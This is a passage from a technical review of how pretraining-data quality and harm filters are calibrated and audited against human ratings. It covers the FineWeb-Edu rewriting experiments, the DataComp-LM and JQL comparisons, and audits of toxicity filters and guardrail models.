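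They then estimated the prevalence of toxic comments for every week of 2022, which came to 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, the estimate for Twitter/X was higher than Reddit's if the curve was assumed to be stable, but lower if the densities were assumed to be stable.

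In May 2022 Perspective API changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick ran the old labelled comments through the new version and fitted new curves. The curve-based estimates then hardly changed, while the density-based ones fell sharply. Wu and Resnick take this as a reason to prefer the curve for toxicity, since commenters on three platforms are unlikely to have become politer in the same week. This evidence is indirect because nobody labelled any comments from 2022.

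### Topic and style

Quality filters score some topics much higher than others. Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier strongly favoured education, history and politics over business, law, entertainment and travel. *Organize the Web* (2025) compared that classifier with DCLM's and found that FineWeb-Edu's changed the mix of topics more, while DCLM's favoured more formats and kept far more comment sections and creative writing.

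The low scores may be correct under the rubric, as with the tweets in the first section. To find miscalibration, the auditor needs human ratings of science pages and travel pages that got the same score.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this more directly in May 2026, when they had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, reword 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two Nvidia classifiers, which learned from different teacher models but use the same embedding model.

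| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Low-scoring pages that pass at 3 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column follows the body of the paper. In the abstract, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz instead attribute the figure of about 7% to the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and this mismatch is in both the preprint and the version published in July 2026. The body is probably more reliable because it lists all three classifiers separately. At a stricter threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier let through about 1% of the rewritten pages and did worst of the three, although its mean score had risen least.

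The appendix to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's preprint shows how large the effect can be on individual pages. Rewriting raised the score of a customer's review of a cup of chocolate tea from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass a threshold of 3 after rounding. The rewritten version has a heading and calls the customer "a user", but gives no more information about the tea. A blog post inviting readers to write haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. A lesson on binary code, already written like teaching material, fell from 4.17 to 4.15.

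Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used another classifier to sort FineWeb into 26 domains, such as science, and took 20,000 pages from each. The rewritten pages scored higher on average than the originals in all 26 domains. In the books and literature domain, about three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above or close to the median of the originals.

If people would rate both versions of a page the same, a score of 3 corresponds to a lower human rating on a page in encyclopedic style than on a chatty one. A crawl with more encyclopedic pages would then have a lower calibration curve, as in the example of the forums and medical pages. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report no human ratings that compare the two versions. Human ratings of a few hundred pairs would show how much of the score increase people think the encyclopedic version deserves.

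The same study found the 0.77-point gap between the teacher model and people, who gave lower scores. Three master's students rated each of the 100 documents, but the result is not an estimate of the gap across the crawl because of how Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose the documents. They started with those whose classifier scores had changed most in the rewriting, which are presumably harder to score than most. From these, they took equal numbers at each of the teacher's scores, although high scores are rare in the crawl.

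The second choice can produce a gap even if the teacher's errors are purely random. When weak pages vastly outnumber excellent ones, many pages scored 4 or 5 are weaker pages that the teacher overrated by chance, and a sample with as many 5s as 1s contains many of them. Weighting each document by how common its teacher score is in the crawl would correct for this, but not for the choice of unstable pages. The result is still good evidence that the teacher can score pages too high, and a reason to repeat the test on a random sample.

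A classifier's scores can also depend on text length. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a classifier to tell OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, from ordinary web text. OpenOrca's texts are shorter, and the classifier learned to give short texts higher scores. The bias disappeared when they matched the lengths by removing long documents from the web text used in training, but not when they changed only the OpenOrca data.

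### Other languages

Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a quality classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French. It ranked French pages much as a classifier trained on French did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. But nine tenths of the French pages scored below 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who chose a threshold such as 0.5 using Nordic pages would discard nearly all the French text, including pages the classifier ranked near the top.

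*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* reports the same pattern for many more languages. Its developers translated about five million web pages into English, scored the translations with English classifiers, and trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original pages. In languages outside its training data, the classifier still scored synthetic encyclopedia articles above ordinary web pages, but it gave both lower scores than in the languages it was trained on. This test is easy to pass because the FineWeb-Edu classifier gives high scores to encyclopedic writing. The developers also compared the multilingual classifier's scores with ratings from three models and found positive correlations in nearly every language they tested. They did not collect human ratings, which Ali and colleagues did for the multilingual scores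 described in the next section.

Both groups avoid the problem of scale by keeping a fixed percentage of each language, such as the top 10%, instead of using one threshold. This needs only a reliable ranking within each language, but it treats every language as if it had the same share of good pages. Suppose 20% of the pages in one language are good and 2% in another, and the classifier ranks both perfectly. Keeping the top 10% discards half the good pages in the first language. In the second, four fifths of the pages it keeps are not good. An auditor therefore still needs human labels in each language to find out what the cut-off score means there.

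### Old and scanned text

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried a toxicity classifier designed for modern web text on Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text. Much of it comes from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers that software has converted from scanned images, often with errors.

The classifier gave 0.99, close to the maximum score, to a Bible passage about which animals to eat and where to eat one's tithe of corn, and to an old report of a drunken man's attack on his mother. It gave 0.97 to a French text about church bell inscriptions that was mostly in capital letters and full of garbled characters. Arnett and colleagues suspect that archaic language, capital letters, scanning errors and words such as "fear" and "army" raise the scores.

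Raters are unlikely to call the church bells text toxic under any definition. The crime report is less clear because it describes violence in detail. Arnett and colleagues count it as harmless because it does not promote violence, but a developer with a stricter rubric might call it toxic, as the classifier did. They chose all these examples from the highest-scoring texts and give no error rate, so the test shows that bad failures occur but not how often. Web crawls also contain these kinds of text, including Bible verses, digitised newspapers and scanned documents.

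Arnett and colleagues responded by training their own classifier, Celadon, on labels from the language model Llama 3.1. People annotated only 15 passages, which the team used to refine Llama's instructions. The team tested Celadon on 133,000 further passages by comparing its output with Llama's labels. *Common Corpus* (2025) warns that Celadon, in turn, may not work on web text without adaptation.

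### Checks and what they cost

The table starts with useful checks that an auditor can run without new labels, then lists those that need people to label documents. For the second kind, it gives the number of documents to label in each group of interest, such as a language, a topic or a year.

| Check | New labels |
|---|---|
| Compare the distribution of scores across topics, languages and crawl dates | None |
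| Score the same pages before and after a change of style, length, capitals or scanning quality | None |
| After an update to the filter, rescore the old labelled sample and refit the curve | None |
| Look for a 20-point difference between two groups in one score band | About 80 per group |
| Look for a 10-point difference between two groups in one score band | About 290 per group |
| Fit a separate binned curve with five bands, each accurate to about 10 points | About 500 per group |

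The sample sizes for detecting a difference assume that 80% of the documents in one group's score band are positive and that the share is lower in the other group's. They give the auditor a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They also assume that the documents are independent, so an auditor whose pages come from the same few websites would need a larger sample.

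Wu and Resnick suggest another check that needs no labels beyond the first sample. The auditor calibrates two independent classifiers on the same labelled documents, then applies both to the new text twice, first assuming that the calibration curve carries over and then assuming that the densities do. If the classifiers agree under only one assumption, that assumption is more plausible. The check is weaker if both classifiers share a bias, as the three in the Wikipedia experiment did.

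When only the mix of texts has changed, the auditor can also reuse old labels by giving more weight to the kinds of document that have become more common. Some of the methods that Moreo reviews estimate these weights by training a classifier to tell the old collection from the new one. But the old sample may contain few of the documents that are now common. Suppose that 100 labelled pages have a score of 0.8, and 90 come from forums and ten from medical sites. If the new crawl has three forum pages for every seven medical ones at that score, each forum label gets a weight of one third and each medical label a weight of seven. The ten medical pages then carry 70% of the weight, and the 100 labels give only about as much precision as 20 equally weighted ones. Labelling another 90 medical pages would be better than relying on these weights.

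When only the prevalence has changed, a small new sample may be enough, because the auditor can estimate the new prevalence and then correct the whole curve with the formula above. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) finds that this takes far fewer new labels than starting again. It includes a simulation with 1,000 labels from the old data and 100 from the new, in which the prevalence fell from 50% to 10%. The saving is smaller for a rare class. If 1% of documents are harmful, a random sample of 100 contains about one harmful document, which is too few to estimate the prevalence well.

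An auditor seldom knows which kind of shift has occurred, and both may have. Wu and Resnick advise labeling a second sample from one of the new collections to see whether the curve or the densities stayed the same. For a crawl that spans a decade, the natural choice is to label a few hundred pages from the oldest year and a few hundred from the newest. If the curves for those two years differ, no single curve is right for both.

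Fitting separate curves for 20 languages, with 500 documents each, takes 10,000 labels, or 30,000 judgments with three raters per document. Wu and Resnick collected about 17,300 for three platforms. It takes fewer labels to start with around 80 documents per group in the band just above the threshold, where an error affects what the filter keeps, and fit full curves only for groups that stand out. Among 26 domains, about one will stand out at the 5% level by chance, so any surprising result needs a second sample before the developer changes a threshold.

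## Do quality scores match human ratings, and does it matter if they do not?

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the DCLM dataset, compared many quality filters by training the same kind of model on the text each one kept. It also measured how well some of the filters agreed with people, and the one that agreed best did not produce the best model. This casts doubt on treating a gap between quality scores and human ratings as a fault in the scores, as the checks in the last section do.

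### The DataComp-LM experiment

Sixteen English-speaking graduate students and professors in AI volunteered to rate 499 random documents. Three people labelled each document as good or bad training text for a language model, and the majority decided the final label. The instructions encouraged them to look through the benchmark tasks that the trained models would face. They also had to consider whether a document would help with requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and whether it contained anything a model should not produce, such as personal information or vulgar language. The examples they saw included a noodle recipe and an article on the pros and cons of travel books, both labelled good, and a page of dial-in details for a prayer line, labelled bad.

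All three raters agreed on 281 documents. Average agreement was 71%, which matches the share of rater pairs that agree, since all three pairs agree on each of those 281 documents and one of the three agrees on each of the others.

Most of the filters were fastText classifiers, which learn to tell a set of good text from the crawl using only words and short word sequences. Another filter, AskLLM, prompts a language model to judge whether a document is helpful. For each filter, Li and colleagues calculated the AUC against the raters' majority labels. They then used each filter to keep roughly the top 15% of the same pool and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens. They tested the models with CORE, an average score over 22 tasks where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

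The best and the worst fastText filters both had an AUC of about 73% against human ratings. AskLLM reached about 82%, but the model trained on its data scored about 28.5 on CORE, while several fastText filters produced models that scored over 31. Filters that agreed more with people gave somewhat better results on StrategyQA, a question-answering benchmark, and somewhat worse results on SQuAD, another. In both cases agreement accounted for less than 30% of the variation in results, and most other tasks showed no visible relationship. Li and colleagues suspect that people pick documents that are too alike, but they left this for others to test.

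If raters called about half of the documents good, sampling error alone gives each AUC a margin of error of about four points either way. AskLLM's nine-point lead is therefore probably real, but the two fastText filters could differ by several points. The comparison between agreement and performance also has only one data point per filter. With ten filters, a correlation that accounted for 30% of the variation would be compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

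Across ten ways of preparing the data, results from these small models had a correlation of 0.96 with results from models of 7 billion parameters, which weakens the objection to their size. Li and colleagues concede that they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between training runs.

The pool matters more because rules and deduplication had already removed much of the spam and broken text, on which people and filters presumably agree most easily. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well they agree on a raw crawl.

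AUC also does not match how the filter is used, because it measures agreement across the whole ranking, while the training data came only from the top 15%. If raters call 40% of the documents good, two filters could each keep 15% of the pool, all of it approved by raters, without sharing a single document. Yes-or-no labels cannot be used to tell which selection is better, and rating documents one at a time cannot measure the variety of a whole selection.

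The raters were also guessing. They answered the developer's real question, as described in the first section, instead of applying a rubric, but even a professor of AI has never seen how a single recipe affects a language model. Part of the question also had little to do with CORE. For example, a rater who rejected an informative page because it contained someone's phone number was following the instructions, but that decision probably wouldn't improve a model's score on a reading comprehension test.

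The evidence supports only a narrower finding, that among filters applied to fairly clean text, closer agreement with people does not guarantee a better model. Agreement may still help. In the main comparison of filters, the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored 28.6, higher than the 27.5 with the rules alone but lower than the 30.2 with the fastText filter.

### A filter built on human ratings

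Ali and colleagues start with human ratings in JQL, their method for filtering web text in many languages. They took 511 English documents that Llama had scored for FineWeb-Edu, 100 at each score from 0 to 4 and all 11 available at 5. Three of fifteen raters scored each document using the FineWeb-Edu rubric. The raters were all colleagues from the same lab, most had a technical background, and some had co-written the paper.

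In a pilot, some raters misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric, so the main study began with a training session. At least two of the three raters then gave the same score to 78.5% of the documents, compared with the 44% expected if they had chosen at random from the six scores.

Ali and colleagues used the human ratings to choose teacher models. They had twelve language models score the same documents and compared the models by their scores' rank correlation with the human ratings. They picked Gemma 3 27B, Mistral 3.1 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, the best models from three different families. Each labelled up to 500,000 pages in each of 35 languages, and the team then trained small classifiers to predict those labels. The classifiers' rank correlation with the human ratings, averaged over the languages, was between about 0.72 and 0.74.

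These correlations would probably be lower on a random sample of a crawl. The sample had about as many 4s as 0s, whereas high scores are rare in a crawl, and documents that differ widely are easier to rank. People also rated only the English originals. For the other languages, Ali and colleagues machine-translated the documents and kept the English ratings, so a correlation for Lithuanian describes translated English pages rather than pages that Lithuanians wrote.

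The filter was tested by training models of 2 billion parameters in 13 languages and comparing them with models trained on FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb that uses only hand-written rules. The filter kept a page only if all three classifiers scored it above a percentile cut-off. With the looser cut-off, it kept 4.8% more tokens than the rules did, and benchmark results at the end of training were 4.6% better on average. With the stricter one, it kept 15.8% fewer tokens and results were 7.2% better. Results showed no clear improvement in Lithuanian and Ukrainian, although the filter kept up to 23% and 33% more text, respectively. Lithuanian pages that passed the rules already scored higher than those in other languages, which may have left less to gain.

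This result does not refute DataComp-LM, because Ali and colleagues compared a learned filter that agrees well with people against a set of rules, and the two differ in much more than agreement. In DataComp-LM, too, the filter that agreed best with people beat the rules. JQL lacks a comparison with a second filter, made in the same way from a teacher that agrees poorly with people. Llama 3.2 3B could have been that teacher, since it was the smallest of the twelve models and ranked documents far worse than the rest.

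An extra experiment in Spanish comes closest to such a test. Gemma tends to score documents about a point too high, so it was among the worst models at matching people's exact scores, but it was among the best at matching their ranking. Llama did well at both. Filters made from Gemma's labels and from Llama's gave very similar models, and the three classifiers together did better than either. Ali and colleagues see this as evidence that ranking matters more than exact scores, but the experiment supports only half of that view. Gemma's error was harmless, which is unsurprising because a percentile cut-off depends only on the ranking. But Gemma and Llama ranked documents about equally well, so comparing them cannot show that better ranking leads to a better model.

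### What smaller samples can establish

Other developers have checked their labels on far fewer documents. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) filtered single lines instead of whole pages. GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from FineWeb as clean or as some kind of low-quality text, such as contact details or navigation menus. Two people then reviewed its labels for 726 lines and corrected those they disagreed with. The model's kappa on whether a line was clean was 0.78 with one person and 0.67 with the other.

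That is good agreement, though people who see a label before they judge it are probably more likely to accept it. The 726 lines also came from only 50 documents. If lines from the same document have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect from the section on sampling reduces them to about 140 independent lines. The sample provides almost no evidence about rare categories. Offensive lines, for example, made up 0.7% of the labelled text, or about five lines in a sample of this size. The two people checked labels from the teacher, GPT-4o mini. The classifier that did the filtering was tested against the teacher's labels on held-out lines, where 88% of the lines it called clean were also clean according to the teacher.

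An Arabic study shows both the use and the limits of a small sample. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) had people label 100 documents as high or low quality. Half were in the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, and half came from Trafilatura, a tool that strips out menus and cookie banners. They tested three fastText classifiers, A, B and C, trained on different combinations of good and bad text. Their reported accuracies and F1 scores are enough to work out the counts.

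| Classifier | Ready-made text: good documents kept, of 3 | Ready-made text: bad documents kept, of 47 | Trafilatura text: good documents kept, of 23 | Trafilatura text: bad documents kept, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 22 | 22 | 3 |

On the ready-made text, classifier A has an accuracy of 94% because it rejects everything. Classifier C is the only one that finds the good documents, but it keeps 47% of the bad ones in the ready-made text and 11% in Trafilatura's. The exact 95% intervals for these two shares, 32% to 62% and 2% to 29%, do not overlap. The 74 bad documents therefore show that C behaves differently on the two kinds of text, a clear case of domain shift, but they are too few to establish how well it does on either. C found all three good documents in the ready-made text, which is compatible with a recall of 29%.

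In *SciLitLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted the FineWeb-Edu classifier to textbooks and research papers, using 50,000 texts labelled by Llama, and removed the lowest-scoring quarter of their corpus. A random sample of 50 texts from the unfiltered corpus would include about 12 that the filter removed. Even if raters agreed with all 12 removals, the filter could still be wrong about one in four removals across the whole corpus.

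An auditor can usually detect a broken classifier with 50 or 100 documents, but needs more to choose between two decent ones. If people agree with a filter on 90% of 50 documents, the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% to 97%. With 500 documents, it runs from 87% to 92%. An auditor needs about 900 documents per filter to have a four-in-five chance of telling a filter with 80% agreement from one with 85%, or somewhat fewer if people rate the same documents for both.

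Benchmarks at this scale can be just as imprecise. AlOtaibi and colleagues trained one model on text that had passed only the rules and another on text that had also passed classifier C. Average accuracy was 34.03% for the first and 34.29% for the second. A third model, trained on pages chosen by a classifier for educational value, reached 34.70%, and the developers used that classifier for their final dataset. When they trained three models on different random samples of the final dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The gain from classifier C is smaller than this, so it could easily be chance.

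### Better benchmark results without better text

A filter can improve a model without selecting the text it is meant to find. Nait Saada and colleagues (ICML 2026) explain how this happens with filters that learn from a set of good text. As the first section described, stricter filtering raises benchmark results, but beyond some point it usually makes the model worse at predicting the good set itself.

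Nait Saada and colleagues took KnowledgePile, a collection of specialised web text that was one of the classifier's good reference sets, and divided it into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. In effect, the filter discards the part of its own reference set that most resembles the crawl, and what remains happens to suit the benchmarks. Training an existing model further on the top tenth improved its results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not.

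They compared this kind of filter with a method that chooses crawl pages so that their mix matches the good set. When the good set was OpenOrca, the collection of instructions and answers, the matching method produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the ARC-Easy benchmark. When the good set was ARC-Easy itself, the matching method did better. Matching the good set therefore helps most when the model is also tested on that set.

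Their most striking claim is that filtered text can be better for training than the good set, even when there is plenty of the good set. Since OpenOrca is too small to train on, they first used it to select 20% of the crawl and treated that as the good set. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this 20% and used it to select the top 1% of the crawl. The model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for the one trained on the 20%. This shows that a strict filter beat a loose one, but it is weaker evidence that a filter can beat text people have chosen by hand.

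Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a definition of quality that needs neither raters nor benchmarks. One set of text is cleaner than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second better than a model trained on the second does. This is possible only because real training is imperfect and noisy text is hard to learn from. When they scrambled the words in some documents, sets with less scrambling mostly counted as cleaner. Sets with higher filter scores did not show this pattern. They conclude that the score measures something closer to style or subject than to cleanness.

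Nait Saada and colleagues advise using filters to remove bad text at scale, not to find a small portion of excellent text. This would reconcile much of the evidence. People and filters could agree on what is bad, which would explain why both AskLLM and JQL improve on rules, and the remaining differences between filters would lie among documents that raters find acceptable. One result from *DataComp-LM* fits this explanation less well. With 7-billion-parameter models, the CORE score rose from 38.7 to 39.8 to 41.0 as the share kept from a pool that had already passed the rules fell from the top 20% to 15% to 10%. Unless nine tenths of that pool was bad, the filter was doing more than removing bad text. Most of the models that Nait Saada and colleagues trained were about twenty times smaller, so their experiments may have missed such gains.

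### Two standards for two purposes

Part of the dispute is about what "quality" means. AlOtaibi and colleagues define it as how well a dataset improves performance on benchmark tasks under fixed training conditions. By this definition, a human rating is only a prediction of quality, and the DataComp-LM raters predicted it poorly. Henriksson and colleagues define high-quality text as continuous, human-written English from the main content of a website. Anyone can check whether a line fits this definition, and a copyright notice would not fit it even if training on it improved benchmark results.

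The first definition is the right one for choosing between quality filters. A developer filters text to get a better model, and people can't reliably tell which documents will produce one. If a filter that raters dislike keeps producing better models, the developer should use it, as long as the gain is larger than the variation between training runs and the benchmarks resemble the model's intended use.

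The second condition matters because the choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of the filters, as StrategyQA and SQuAD did. The winning fastText filter in DataComp-LM was trained on instructions with answers and on popular explanations from a Reddit forum, which are closer in form to many benchmark questions than a diary or a short story is. Using Wikipedia as the examples of good text instead lowered the CORE score from 41.0 to 35.7 at the larger scale. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that such filters should be seen only as a way to align training text with evaluations. Text that no benchmark covers, such as fiction or a dialect, can disappear from the training data without lowering any score.

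Human judgment is the right standard for claims about the text itself. If a developer describes a dataset as educational, that claim is true or false whatever the model scores on benchmarks, so the 0.77-point gap between a teacher model and people, described in the last section, would matter. Human judgment is also the right standard for a claim that a filter treats equally good pages in two dialects alike, because a benchmark average cannot test that.

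Human ratings are also a cheaper way to catch a failure than training a model, and they would have ruled out Classifier A without a training run. The 499 documents in DataComp-LM required about 1,500 judgments, or 25 hours of work at a minute each. Each of the models it compared took about 240 hours on an H100 chip, and the 7-billion-parameter models took at least 3,700.

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning are little help in evaluating harm filters, because a model can do well on them however much abuse its training data contained. A developer can test the trained model for harmful output, but even if the model does well, people still need to read the flagged text to find out how many harmless pages the filter removed.

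## How often do people agree with filters that remove harmful text?

In June 2026 Marco Stranisci, A Pranav and colleagues published *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. For this audit, two people read sentences from Common Crawl that harm filters had flagged, and they would have kept 88.5% of them. They would also have kept 91.3% of the sentences flagged by guardrails, which are models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. If the first figure held for a whole crawl, harm filters would discard nearly eight documents that people want to keep for every one that they don't.

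### Four filters and three guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues took 102,727 English documents from a 2024 crawl and kept only the sentences that mention a gender or a regional origin. They found these sentences using word lists of terms such as nationalities and gender identities, and software that recognised people's names. They looked up the gender and country of birth of the people named in Wikidata, a public database.

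Two of the four filters are word lists: Hatebase, which contains slurs, and a list of sexual vocabulary from Shutterstock. The other two are classifiers, one released with the training dataset Dolma and the other, HateBERT, trained on text from Reddit communities that had been shut down for abuse. The three guardrails are Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. Each received the sentences as if a user had typed them, although guardrails are not made for web text.

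The systems often disagreed with one another. Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, but Llama-Guard had only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock filter, a list of sexual words that ignores context, had a kappa of about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama-Guard. The other three filters, two of which are trained classifiers, agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

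Some of this disagreement is about what counts as harm. Each guardrail labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged "unsafe". More than two thirds of Llama-Guard's "unsafe" labels were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters targets. But three quarters of MD-Judge's, covering 2,948 sentences, were for toxicity and the representation of groups, which three of the filters do target. Because a model assigned these labels, they don't show that the filters missed 2,948 harmful sentences.

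The next table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged for some of the groups. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

| Sentences that mention | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
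| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that filters and guardrails flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. The pattern is clear for the Shutterstock list and the guardrails, but not for the other filters. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, because its slurs target other groups.

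The rates are also hard to interpret because, according to the paper's methods section, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. A filter's rate can therefore differ between groups even if it over-flags neither. For example, if the Shutterstock list flags 20 out of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag 20 more about the first group but only 5 more about the second, the list's rate among flagged sentences is 50% for the first group and 80% for the second. The published numbers also do not quite fit the paper's description. The four filters' rates for men add up to 77%, so at least 23% of the sentences about men were not flagged by any filter. Either way, the table does not estimate how much text about each group a filter would remove from a crawl.

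The figures for Central America also look odd because three systems flagged almost every sentence, while the slur list flagged almost none. A few websites that repeat the same template could produce such a result. The audit's confidence intervals would not account for that repetition, because they treat every sentence as independent.

### Testing the 88.5% figure

The two raters, a man and a woman, were linguistics undergraduates interning with the research team. They decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences, and could describe the harm that might follow from keeping or removing it. The question was deliberately about this trade-off, so a rater could choose to keep a sentence they considered toxic.

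The most common reason people gave for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information. For example, they wanted to keep a sentence flagged by Dolma's classifier that explains how someone examines a wart by scraping off a little skin. The next most common reason was that the sentence expressed a political viewpoint. Some decisions are more debatable. A developer could reasonably want to remove both a sentence advertising call girls in Hyderabad and one promoting webcam performers, but people wanted to remove only the second. They said it objectified the performers, whereas removing the first might make sex workers feel unrepresented.

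Stranisci and colleagues grouped the sentences by whether the filters and guardrails agreed, and deliberately oversampled those on which they disagreed. They report no reweighting, so the 88.5% applies only to the flagged sentences in this sample. The figure for all flagged sentences could be very different. Suppose the guardrails agree with the filters on 80% of flagged sentences, and people would keep 60% of those and 95% of the rest. People would then keep 67% of everything the filters flag. In a sample where the guardrails agreed on only 20%, people would keep 88%. The true figure is probably below 88.5%, since people are presumably more willing to keep a sentence when some of the systems don't flag it. Counting how often each pattern of agreement occurs in the full collection would be enough to correct the estimate, and the team has released its data.

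Earlier research found that filters using lists of sexual words remove harmless text by queer people and sex educators. Every sentence in this test mentions a gender or an origin, which makes the test harder than filtering a typical crawl. The filters may be more accurate on spam or abuse that mentions neither.

The form asked whether to remove "this document", but the raters were judging single sentences. This could bias the result in either direction. A harmless sentence may come from a pornographic page that the raters would want removed. On the other hand, when Google researchers built the training dataset C4, they discarded any page that contained a word from the sexual word list, so a single crude sentence could remove a long and useful article.

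The two raters disagreed on 15% of the sentences (kappa 0.46, discussed in the next section). There was no majority to settle these splits, and the paper does not explain how it counted them. Treating every split as "keep" instead of "remove" would raise the share kept in the whole sample by 15 percentage points. Stranisci and colleagues call their work a first-pass audit and consider two raters enough to establish only the direction of the disagreement. That seems right, because the audit is good evidence that these systems flag many sentences that careful readers would keep, but a developer can't learn from it how many.

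### Expert labels for whole pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had people label whole web pages, and their results are much more favourable to filters. A page is labelled toxic if it promotes harm, topical if it only discusses harm, and safe otherwise. For example, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic, while a company's introduction to ethical hacking is topical.

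The test set TTP-Eval contains 491 web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a very broad prompt, screened one million random pages from Common Crawl and picked out about 50,000 that might involve any kind of harm. The test set combines a selection of these, covering many topics, with some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of assessing such content, labelled every page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. They then discussed the pages on which they disagreed.

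The team used these labels to test the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP), a more detailed set of instructions for GPT-4o.

| Kind of harm | Toxic pages in the test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activity | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
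| Toxic in any way | | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from the section on calibration, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51 on the same pages. The experts agreed with four out of five of its flags, whereas the two students in the 2026 audit agreed with fewer than one in eight of the flags they reviewed. The two studies differed in their filters, text and question, so the figures don't contradict each other. Quoting only one would give a very misleading picture of harm filters.

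TTP did worst on pages that report hateful statements or violence without endorsing them. These errors matter because topical pages are common. TTP itself labeled 10.6% of pages in FineWeb as topical and 3.9% as toxic.

The results probably overstate the prompt's accuracy, because Mendu and colleagues revised it repeatedly to improve its score on TTP-Eval. The same prompt worked much less well with other models, and recall dropped to 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B. Some of the results are also based on very few pages. For self-inflicted harm, the prompt must have flagged 17 pages, 10 of them correctly, which is compatible with a precision anywhere from 33% to 82%.

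Recall also depends on the broad prompt, since the experts could hardly label toxic pages that the prompt had thrown out. The prompt caught all of the roughly 200 harmful pages that the team had found with search engines, but those pages may have been easier to recognise than harmful pages from a crawl.

The test set also contains a different mix of harms from Common Crawl. The filter's recall averages 70% over the toxic labels in the test set. Weighting the five kinds of harm by how common each is in Common Crawl raises the average to 82%, because sexual content makes up about half of the toxic pages there and is the easiest to detect. The 82% is only a rough guide, because the weights come from the prompt's own labels. The 87% precision could be higher or lower in the crawl, which has fewer toxic pages but also fewer of the difficult topical ones.

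GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole crawl, so the team used it as the teacher for HarmFormer, a small classifier that reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page. HarmFormer has an F1 score of 0.85 for toxic pages, measured against the teacher's labels. If its mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's, it finds perhaps two thirds of the pages that the experts would call toxic. For hate and violence, it found only 44% of the pages that the teacher had labelled toxic. The team also tested HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts with labels from OpenAI, where it had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84. Those texts are sentences rather than pages, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifier handles a crawl.

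### Developers' own checks

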